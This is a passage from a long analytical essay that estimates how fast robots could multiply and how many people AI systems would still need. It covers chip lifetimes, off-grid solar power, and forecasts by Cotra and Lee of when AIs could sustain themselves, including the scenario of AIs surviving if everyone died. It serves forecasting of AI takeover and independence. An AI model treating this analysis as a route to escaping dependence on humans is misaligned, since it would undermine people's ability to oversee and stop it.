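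The time the AIs had to build any of this would depend on how long their existing chips lasted. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of graphics processors at five to seven years, while others think they could last for decades if kept cool and clean. If failures are random, fewer than 4% of the processors would still work after 20 years if their average life is six years, and about half would if it is 30 years. The shorter estimate may partly reflect how soon owners replace old processors with better ones, which an AI that couldn't get new ones wouldn't be able to do.

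### Keeping the power on

All of this work needs electricity, and without people the grid would probably fail long before the chips did. Software already adjusts generator output from second to second, and automatic switches cut off a damaged line almost instantly. But people still deliver fuel, overhaul turbines, cut back trees and repair lines after storms. A typical American nuclear plant employs 500 to 800 people. When a large transformer fails, the replacement is often custom-built and can take more than two years to arrive.

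If all these people died suddenly, large parts of the grid might fail within days, although nobody has tested this. Some hydroelectric plants could run longer. Automatic switches would protect much of the equipment, but robots would have to find each fault, fix it and restart the power stations in the right order.

AI systems could avoid the grid by using solar panels, which last about 30 years. This works well on a small scale. A server with eight leading graphics processors draws about 10 kilowatts. Panels produce on average about a fifth of their maximum output, so the server would need 50 kilowatts of panels, or 125 ordinary ones, which would fit on a supermarket roof. It would also need 160 kilowatt-hours of storage to get through 16 hours without sun, equal to two or three electric-car batteries. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but a competent electrician, or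 a robot with the same skills, could rewire them.

A large AI population couldn't run this way for long. Tesla alone expected to have 400 megawatts of computers for training AI by the end of 2026, according to a shareholder update quoted by ETV Bharat. That is 40,000 times the power the single server uses. Powering those computers would take five million panels and about 90,000 car batteries, not counting what cooling or cloudy weeks would add. Robots would have to collect and connect them all while the computers controlling the robots were short of power.

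Panels and batteries wear out too. A solar cell is much easier to make than a chip, because it has no fine circuits and its silicon can be less pure. Even so, China makes more than 80% of the world's panels, in factories that depend on the same quartz mines, furnaces and repair crews as many other industries. A few thousand processors might run on salvaged equipment for decades, but to keep today's data centres going, robots would have to take over the grid within days.

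## How fast could robots multiply if they built one another?

If robots took over all this work, from the mines and the power grid to the assembly line, they could use much of what they made to build more robots. Their numbers would then grow exponentially for a time. Researchers measure the speed of this growth by the robot doubling time, which is how long it takes the number of robots to double. Two studies estimate it at about a year with today's technology, assuming that machines do all the work and put everything they make into further growth.

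### Production run by people

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and were doubling their output every six months. At that pace, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. They don't rely on this trend, because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easy, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Makers of industrial arms, a mature product, made about 570,000 in 2025 and take about eight years to double their output.

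Demand for humanoids would jump if they could do most manual work. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand, mostly in wartime, to see how quickly manufacturers might respond. The table shows the manufacturers' output each year as a multiple of the previous year's.

| Product | Before the surge | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
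| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 |

They conclude that a surge multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Two of the six cases fall outside that range: rubber, at more than 4.6, and drones, at about 1.2. If the surge for humanoids came at the end of 2027, this would mean 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

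Factories and parts would probably keep the number lower. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a humanoid factory in China could take six to nine months if money were no constraint. A new one in the West would take two years or more, though a company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. To make ten million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

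The scarcest parts are reducers. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, mostly in the joints that bear the most weight, and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year only if nobody else buys any. Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to at least double their output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, or to multiply it by 10 to 30 if demand surges.

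Allowing for these limits, Denain and Rivière think humanoid makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. All these scenarios assume ordinary human managers and workers. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that help build robots, because they expect this to matter only after many capable robots are already at work.

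### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar study that later period in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI. Forethought uses "industrial explosion" to mean robot factories building more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to have three stages.

The process would begin with AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work on an AI system's moment-to-moment instructions. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch and correct them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the AI would make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the manual workforce would double as office workers changed jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output. The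 gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work and, unlike robots, they can't be manufactured.

Fully autonomous robot factories would come next, and growth could compound because robots would supply the labour. Eventually, extremely small machines might build things almost atom by atom, which is called nanotechnology. Small organisms copy themselves faster than large ones. A fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks, so in *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar suggested days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. One of the two researchers replied that "upper bound" had been the wrong term, but that the true limit could also be slower, since fruit flies can't rebuild an economy. The animals show that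 fast copying is possible, which is weak evidence that machines able to build factories could copy themselves as fast.

### Two routes to a doubling time of a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for the first robot factories in two ways. They assume today's machines and an unlimited supply of AI to run them.

They begin by comparing the value of factories with what the factories produce. If a billion dollars' worth of plant makes half a billion dollars' worth of new plant a year, it takes two years to copy itself. American manufacturing had physical capital worth $5.4 trillion in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, after subtracting the materials it bought. The doubling time is therefore

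5.4/2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Their essay gives billions instead of trillions, which must be a slip, because all private plant and equipment in the United States totals about $27 trillion in Binder's data. The ratio is the same either way. Their summary table also inverts the formula, dividing yearly output by capital, but the worked example correctly divides capital by yearly output.

They then revise the two-year estimate to about a year or less. The original figure leaves out labour, which is roughly half the total cost, and large factories often take more than a year to build. Both would lengthen the doubling time, but they think robots working day and night would more than make up for this, and better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

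The other method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

This is too fast, because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the owner might spread over ten years of production. If robots have to double in one year, they must build the extra factories in that year, so this part of the cost becomes ten times as large. If f is the factory's share of the robot's price, the doubling time T in years satisfies

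240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − f + 10f/T).

If the factory accounts for one fifth of the price, T is 1.1 years. If it accounts for half, T is about 1.5 years, and if it accounts for the whole price, T is 2 years. Davidson and Hadshar reach one to two years by a rougher argument that also allows for the extra expense of building quickly. They then halve this to about a year or less, assuming that half the cost of a robot is human mental work, which AI would do almost for free. They rightly put less weight on this method, because a robot can earn $240,000 by packing boxes without making any part of another robot.

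*The Industrial Explosion* is not entirely consistent about the initial doubling time, which one passage gives as "a few years". In a reply below it, one author also pointed out that the analysis implicitly assumes all output is reinvested. People now consume about 80% of output, and if they went on doing so, the number of robots would take five times as long to double, or about five years instead of one.

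### An economy that makes all its own inputs

Davidson and Hadshar's ratio treats a dollar of output as if it could become any machine. Binder instead tracks which industry makes what, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables describe about 400 industries in 2017. Other government data show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

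Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out the fastest an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs and reinvests everything. Suppose, for example, that an economy has only two industries, machinery and steel, and 300 identical machines that can work in either. In a year, a machine in the machinery industry builds one new machine and uses 10 tons of steel, while a machine in the steel industry makes 20 tons.

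| Machines building machines | Machines making steel | Steel made | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 3,000 tons | 150, with half the steel left over |
| 200 | 100 | 2,000 tons | 200 |
| 250 | 50 | 1,000 tons | 100, because the steel runs out |

The economy grows fastest when two machines build machines for every one that makes steel. To find the rate directly, let m be the number of machines built per year, s the tons of steel made, and g the growth rate. All the steel goes into machines, so s = 10m. The new machines must enlarge both industries at the rate g. The machinery industry needs m machines to produce its output, and the steel industry needs s/20, so

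m = g × (m + s/20) = g × 1.5m,

which gives g = 2/3. If each new machine starts work at once, the doubling time is ln 2/g, or just over a year. If a tenth of the machines also wore out each year, g would fall to 0.57 and the doubling time would rise to 1.2 years.

Binder sets out the full calculation in a series of technical essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). It works the same way but covers about 400 industries, including one that makes robots and one that runs the computers that control them. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that every industry keeps using its 2017 methods. Each row of the table adds a complication to those in the rows above it.

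| What Binder includes | Doubling time with today's working hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

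Similar calculations for other rich countries, with free labour, mostly gave doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years. Binder also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The last row shows slower growth, presumably because it includes the delays and the more expensive resources.

A $30,000 humanoid that did $30-an-hour work day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy takes far longer to double because it also has to copy its steelworks, power stations and machine tools. In the fastest-growing version, robots make up only 1.4% of output, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third. In his August article, Binder says even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in his tables, that rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours.

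### Starting from today's economy

A real economy would grow more slowly at first, because it doesn't make goods in the proportions needed for the fastest growth. In the two-industry example, an economy that began with 250 machines building machines and 50 making steel would have to expand its steelmaking before it could grow at its maximum rate. Machinery is about 1% of American output today, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

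In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models growth industry by industry while holding people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow because it is already large and power stations need so much equipment. With today's working hours, its first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic building delays lengthen it to about four. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for their parts would save a few months at most, because most are already in use.

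If plants run day and night, the number of robots in Binder's model passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that the first few years are broadly similar to Denain and Rivière's scenario for a surge in demand. That similarity is a reasonable check on the early numbers, but not on the later growth, which Denain and Rivière didn't try to estimate. Binder's model also assumes a planner who always invests in the right industry, while real investors would make mistakes.

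### When one part is missing

The calculation changes completely if robots can make everything except one part. Suppose people make that part and can supply enough for P robots a year. The fleet then grows by at most P robots a year, however many robots are available to build more. Growth is linear instead of exponential, and it stops when all the new robots are needed to replace old ones. If each robot lasts L years, this happens at

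N = P × L.

The world now makes enough reducers for 500,000 humanoids a year. If that supply stayed fixed and each robot lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 2.5 million. The table compares this fleet with one that doubles every year, both starting with 500,000 new robots.

| Year | Robots make every part | People make one part, in fixed supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
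| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| 3 | 4 million | 2 million |
| 4 | 8 million | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 16 million | 2.5 million |
| 10 | 512 million | 2.5 million |

There is no difference in the first year, so it would be hard to tell from early growth whether a part was missing. The limit would be higher if robots lasted longer or reused the part. If they salvaged it from half of all scrapped robots, the fleet would level off at 5 million. But if people made 20% more of the part each year, the fleet would eventually grow by 20% a year too, doubling in almost four years.

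The economists Jones and Tonetti build the same idea into a model of automation. They assume that every task is essential, so total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. Binder answers that people freed from other jobs could do the tasks that machines couldn't. That would help if making the missing part required more workers, but would help less if it required a machine that takes years to build.

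Reducers would probably not be the missing part for long. Denain and Rivière point out that making them requires micrometre rather than nanometre precision and doesn't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding. Advanced chips are a more likely bottleneck, because making them depends on lithography machines that only one company sells.

### What prices leave out

Both studies measure machines in dollars, but machines of equal value aren't interchangeable. Bakery ovens can't make chips, for example. Binder's tables separate ovens from chip-making equipment, but with 400 industries they are still too coarse to show every bottleneck. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that production of the most advanced chips might be a bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions, and that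 the economy could make up for long waits by expanding chip production more. He admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the problem might not show up in the tables because it is grouped into a larger industry.

The small share is not very reassuring, since the lack of a minor part can stop production, as the missing magnets did for Tesla's robots. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, in effect assuming that American industry could make the chips and magnets it now imports, using the methods of its existing factories.

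Prices can also make machines look harder to copy than they are. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth*, an essay arguing that growth could be faster, gives the example of hospital MRI scanners, which are expensive largely because skilled people put a lot of work into small numbers of scanners and of the machines that make them. If AI did that work almost for free, the scanners would be much cheaper to copy. This affects Davidson and Hadshar's ratio more than Binder's result, because Binder follows goods from one industry to the next and removes human labour at every stage.

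A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* used energy instead of dollars to estimate how quickly machinery could reproduce itself. According to the commenter, making a kilogram of industrial machinery takes about 100 million joules, and each kilogram can use 1 to 10 watts. These figures imply a doubling time of four months to three years, a wider range than the commenter's "several months to a year". The agreement with the other estimates is useful, but the commenter's main sources describe designs for factories in space, and the calculation assumes that no machine is ever idle.

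### Waiting for new factories

A factory produces nothing while it is being built, and in a fast-growing economy that delay is costly. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes an economy whose machines could copy themselves at a rate r if new ones started work immediately. If they start only after a delay of d years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−g×d).

With r = 0.8, the doubling time is about 10 months with no delay, 14 months with a six-month delay and 22 months with a two-year delay. The delay matters more as r rises. If better methods double r to 1.6, the doubling time halves to about 5 months with no delay, but falls only from 22 months to 15 with a two-year delay.

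The delay in the formula is shorter than the building time because materials arrive throughout the work. If a factory takes six months to build, the average part waits about three months for it to be finished. Binder thinks robots working day and night could build factories in three to six months, and cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days to build. One car plant that people built under exceptional conditions is weak evidence for a whole economy, especially for chip factories, where installing and adjusting the equipment can take longer than constructing the building.

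### Would each doubling be faster than the last?

Robots might also get easier to make as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time production doubles. In most of the estimates Davidson and Hadshar collected for several industries, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

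Suppose it takes three doublings and that each of these takes a year at first. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. The total time is

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) years,

which never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. Something else would therefore have to slow the growth down. Davidson and Hadshar think that this would be energy. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered humanoids as efficient as people, it could support about 100 trillion of them. Getting there from 100,000 robots takes 30 doublings, or 30 years at a steady one a year.

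The difference between 6 and 30 years depends on learning curves, and they admit there is no trustworthy robot data for those curves. The curves also measure falling costs, but a cheaper factory doesn't necessarily take less time to build. When a reader asked whether the curves eventually flatten, one of the two agreed that they probably do as a technology approaches its limits, until research produces a different technology.

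Binder estimates faster growth without assuming any new technology. Once labour is nearly free, he argues, an automated economy could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more workers and less equipment. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used less machinery per ton of steel than a modern one, which makes it attractive if robots supply the labour. He estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with these changes, but describes them as a mixed set of effects, each with its own uncertainties.

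### Ore and energy

Growth could also slow because resources run short. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that opening a mine typically takes over a decade of exploration and studies, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. A co-author replied that the paper assumes away human obstacles such as permits, and that slow construction doesn't prevent fast growth. If robots doubled every year and a mine took three years to build, they could start eight times as many mines in each three-year period as in the one before. This answers the point about construction, but the additional mines would also need enough suitable deposits.

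Binder finds that lower-grade ores would slow growth only slightly, because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if copper, nickel and similar mines needed two to three times as much equipment per ton, his estimate of the growth rate, 0.79 a year, would fall by only about 0.02. Oil is scarcer, and he estimates that building enough plant and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains.

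Solar panels have a limit of their own, because they take time to generate the energy that went into making them. Estimates of this payback time range from one to four years. If all the energy from a set of panels went into making more of them, they would double in

payback time × ln 2,

or between 8 months and 2.8 years. Robots would need energy for everything else too. If only half went into new panels, doubling would take between 1.4 and 5.5 years. Another reader replied that no law of physics requires a payback time of a year, since some plants double within days. That is a fair point about future technology, but both studies start with today's.

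Binder calculates that an economy running entirely on solar power would grow at a rate of 0.45 per year, doubling every 1.5 years, before accounting for building delays and consumption. He included only four hours of battery storage, which he agreed was far too little after a reader objected. For nuclear power, which needs less storage, he calculates a doubling time of 1.4 years.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects more generally that steady exponential growth requires output to rise exactly in proportion to capital. If output rises with capital to the power α, with α even slightly below 1, each round of investment adds proportionally less and growth eventually fades, though this can take a long time. With α = 0.9 and an initial doubling time of a year, the economy would still be doubling about every 15 months after growing tenfold, and every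 two years after growing a thousandfold.

### Full automation and the power to stop it

The most serious objection to these growth estimates concerns their starting point. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that most predictions of fast robotics progress assume powerful AI will solve the remaining problems without specifying what they are. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. Binder supports his starting point with the history of remotely controlled machines, but the growth rates are not evidence that robots will be able to wire a humanoid or service a lithography machine. A reader who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) concluded that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

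People could also decide not to allow it. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because he concludes that some government would always allow the robots. If one American state banned them, companies would build them in another, and if the whole country banned them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. If both economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival.

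That government would still need chips, magnets and the machines to make them. As long as only a few countries produce these, those countries could hold the others back, as China did when its export licences delayed Tesla's robots. Once a country's robots could make every part themselves, foreign governments would lose that power.

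## How many people would AI still need, and until when?

AI systems would probably stop needing people gradually. As machines took over more of the work, the number of people they relied on could fall to a few thousand long before it reached zero. In a June 2026 discussion with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but she said she doesn't know the real number and would like somebody to work it out.

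### Counting the people

Cotra wants a detailed map of everything needed to make and run millions of AIs, including the machines, power plants and people. Researchers would record what people and robots each do at every step, estimate how many people could suddenly die without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time.

Counting the people AI would still need first requires deciding where the AI industry ends. Collier, the moderator, found it hard to separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy, since somebody also has to mine the ore and organise transport. These workers need food, housing and medical care, so a full count would include some farmers and doctors.

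Shared facilities also complicate the count. Suppose a power station has 600 staff and sells 5% of its electricity to data centres. Dividing the staff in proportion to the electricity gives 30 people for AI. But 30 people couldn't run the station, so the data centres would lose their power unless most of the 600 kept working. The proportional figure measures how much labour AI uses, but Cotra asked how many people it couldn't do without. The answer also depends on the time period, because losing the power workers would affect data centres within days, while losing the chip workers would affect them only after years.

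Automation reduces the number of people needed, but growth increases it. If W is the number of people who sustain AI today, s the share of their work that machines still can't do, and G the size of the AI industry compared with today's, then the number of people needed is roughly

N = W × s × G.

The table uses 20 million for W, in line with Cotra's guess.

| Share of the work that needs people | AI industry at today's size | AI industry 20 times as large |
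|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 million | 400 million |
| 5% | 1 million | 20 million |
| 1% | 200,000 | 4 million |
| 0.005% | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Lee expects machines to take over 95–99% of a typical job and companies to hire people for the rest. If the total amount of work stayed the same as today, AI would still depend on 200,000 to a million people. For AI to need only a thousand people, machines would have to do 99.995% of the work.

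### Workers with cameras and earpieces

The kind of people AI needs also matters, because a million people off the street are much easier to find than a million chip engineers. Cotra therefore suggests forecasting a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand people without special skills sustain an AI population. They would wear head-mounted cameras, and the AI would tell them what to do through earpieces. Millions of robots would do most of the physical work, and the people would do the rest.

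Lee thinks that people directed by AI could, in theory, sustain an AI-run society a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He thinks this would take tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand, and he hopes people wouldn't accept it.

AI-directed labour could come before capable robots because human workers already have good hands, a sense of touch and bodies that heal. Forethought points out that only the AI's thinking has to improve, and that an ordinary phone has the camera and microphone the AI would need. Companies could introduce AI-directed labour quickly if regulations and workers allowed it.

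Forethought's estimate that AI direction could double a worker's output rests partly on studies in which the best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. Good instructions could close some of this gap, but some of it probably comes from strength or years of practice, which instructions can't supply.

To direct somebody through a repair, the AI has to follow what is happening. According to *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, the glasses must recognise the current step, the relevant tool or object, which earlier steps are complete, and what the worker may do next. In the field, they must also cope with weak networks and partial video. The survey recommends judging such systems by how long the job takes, how much must be redone and how hard the worker finds it, rather than by how well they recognise objects.

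Companies already sell simpler versions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Samsara has voice agents that can talk to crews repairing power lines and to truck drivers arriving at unfamiliar sites. Frontier Audio makes headsets and shoulder microphones that let workers talk to an AI system while their hands are busy. Tom's Guide reports that Amazon's drivers are getting AI glasses. Most of these tools give information and alerts to people who already know their jobs, so they are still far from the system Cotra describes.

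AI agents can also hire people directly. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in 2026, people list their skills and location, and AI agents pay them in cryptocurrency for errands. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* suggested that the site might be a joke. Gizchina's *AI agents are now hiring humans for physical tasks* reported that over 81,000 people had registered but only 82 AI agents were active. Only a fraction of those people had connected a wallet to receive payment. In its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, RentAHuman says it is now also trying out a laundromat managed by AI.

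### How well AI guides inexperienced people

The best evidence on AI-directed work comes from ultrasound scans of the heart. The operator must hold a probe at exactly the right place and angle on the patient's chest, which normally takes long training. Guidance software analyzes the image, gives the operator instructions for moving the probe, and records automatically when the view is good enough.

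The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such program in 2020. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the main study behind it, in which eight nurses who had never used ultrasound scanned 240 patients after a short course. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, each of 240 patients had one scan by an expert and another by a novice with AI guidance. Five cardiologists assessed the scans without knowing who had done them, and their assessments didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Of the clips that the software recorded automatically, 99.7% were good enough for diagnosis, compared with 40.5% of those recorded manually. This may be because the novices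 relied on the software to recognise a good picture, or because they recorded manually mainly when the patient was hard to scan.

Guidance worked less well in rural and remote communities. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, nurses, health workers and general physicians scanned 181 people after online lessons and a day in the laboratory. Of the views they took from beside the breastbone, 72% were usable, compared with only 55% of those from the tip of the heart. Physicians did better than the others, and operators improved from their eleventh scan onwards, so training and practice still mattered even with the software's guidance.

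Two small trials at Western Michigan University's medical school also suggest that users need some skill. Each tested 14 novices, who had a ten-minute lecture and ten minutes of practice, and 10 doctors with more experience. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, AI guidance improved the experienced doctors' heart scans but not the novices'. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* found no immediate improvement in abdominal scans, although the software in that trial only labelled organs and graded the image.

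Heart scans are also unusually suitable for AI guidance. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of the field, notes that the standard views are well defined and that most studies measure whether experts consider the pictures adequate. A bad picture does no damage, and the software receives a new image immediately after every movement, whereas a novice repairing a chip-making machine might not discover a mistake for weeks.

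The largest test of longer and more varied work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through a set of biology tasks, including growing human cells and producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

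| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to how many people finished, but only nine did in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants with AI got further on average and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.6.

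The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and chemicals. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it than by reading about it. Participants typed questions when they wanted help, 23 a day on average, and had no AI watching through a camera and correcting each movement. The models also date from mid-2025. The trial shows that access to a knowledgeable AI didn't turn novices into competent technicians, but it didn't test the system Cotra has in mind.

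*AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (2026) is closer to factory work. Its software used video filmed from the worker's point of view to identify the next step in a disassembly job. It was right 76% of the time in one set-up and 84% of the time after training on four expert recordings. At 84%, a worker who followed every instruction would have about a 3% chance (0.84²⁰) of getting through 20 steps without a wrong one. The researchers consider the system good enough to advise a worker who makes the decisions, but they processed the video afterwards and didn't test live guidance.

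AI-directed workers could also help to train robots to replace them, since the cameras that guide the workers could record their movements. But *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns that records of movement leave out information such as how hard a person presses. Brooks sees the same gap in robots' training data.

### The last few per cent

Even if machines could do nearly everything, a shortage of people to do the rest might hold back growth. Binder thinks this would matter less than it seems, because the people whom machines replaced could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, each unit of output would need a twentieth as much human labour, so the same workforce could support 20 times the output. Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks too by the time the economy had grown that much.

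Lee argues that the remaining tasks will be scattered across many places. People mine, cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't.

Binder's result depends on how easily workers can change jobs. Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers and, after automation, needs only 50 of them to produce today's output: 20 in mines, 20 on power and telephone lines, and 10 in factories. At present, 25 people know mine work, 40 know line work and 135 know factory work, while the other 800 work in offices and shops. If everyone could do any job anywhere, the economy could grow to 1,000/50 = 20 times its current size.

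If nobody could change jobs, the mines would run short of workers first. They need 20 workers per unit of output and have only 25, so output could grow by 25% at most, while hundreds of office workers would have nothing to do. The table shows what happens as more office and shop workers become able to move to jobs that are short-staffed.

| Office and shop workers who can move | Largest possible output, compared with today |
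|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 times |
| 100 | 4.1 times |
| 400 | 11.6 times |
| 800 | 20 times |

If AI instructions through an earpiece could replace years of training, people could change jobs more easily. This would support Binder, but workers would still have to get to Chile. Suppose machines around the world need people to make a million small repairs a day, each taking 15 minutes. Without any travel, about 31,000 people working eight-hour days could do them all. With an hour of travel per repair, it would take about 156,000 people, and with three hours and 45 minutes, half a million. Lee is right that distance can make a small amount of work require a lot of people. Better planning or remote-controlled robots could reduce the travel, though, and companies could pay people to live near the mines, as they do now.

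Binder and Lee also ask different questions. Binder asks how much an economy can produce with the workers it has, and Lee asks how many workers it can't do without. Both could be right, because in Binder's example output grows twentyfold and the economy ends up needing its whole workforce again. So an AI industry could grow very fast for years without needing fewer people.

### Ten years or fifty?

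Cotra and Lee have both forecast when AI will be self-sufficient by her definition, which would bring the number of necessary people to zero.

| Forecast | Probability or date |
|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Possible within five years, more likely than not within ten |
| Cotra, June 2026 | More likely than not within ten years, and possibly sooner |
| Lee, June 2026 | Under 10% within 20 years; median of 50 years; 10–20% chance that it never happens |

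Cotra explained in January that, under her forecast, the AIs could probably survive and keep growing for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. Lee's numbers imply a more than 40% chance that self-sufficiency arrives between about 2046 and 2076. Both forecasts are personal judgements, and neither comes from a detailed model.

Cotra expects AI to speed up its own development first. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three milestones for any industry:

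- Adequacy: without people, the machines could still produce something, however little.
- Parity: removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: removing the people would increase output.

No major industry has ever reached adequacy, since even the most mechanised farm produces nothing if all the people leave. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity in another couple, and supremacy within a year after that. The resulting AIs would need far less data to learn new skills, including how to control robots and make chips. After that, AI production would mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry's adoption of such systems by more than a couple of years.

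Adequacy in AI production would not be enough for self-sufficiency. Suppose processors last six years on average, and each year factories make half as many new ones as already exist. Without people, the machines would have to produce a third of that output just to replace those that wore out. If they managed only a tenth, the AI population would slowly die out.

Lee bases his forecast on how long physical products take to spread. About ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving car software already handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. Waymo now has working cars but will still need years to replace most taxis. Lee expects that going from a robot prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots will take 10 to 20 years. He doesn't think anyone is close to building that prototype.

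Brooks agrees that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the roboticist Goldberg says robots can now run a half marathon faster than a person but aren't close to human dexterity. Neither gives a date for self-sufficiency, but their views support Lee's claim that an impressive demonstration is little help in predicting when robots will do most of the work.

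Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is plausible. Denain and Rivière estimate that in a surge of demand, output of mature types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months. Going from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to 100 million a year would take almost 13 doublings, or 10 to 17 years at that pace. At the recent pace of a doubling every six months, it would take a little over six years. Cotra thinks millions of bodies would be enough for an AI population of reasonable size, and reaching five million humanoids a year would take about eight doublings, or 7 to 11 years at the slower pace.

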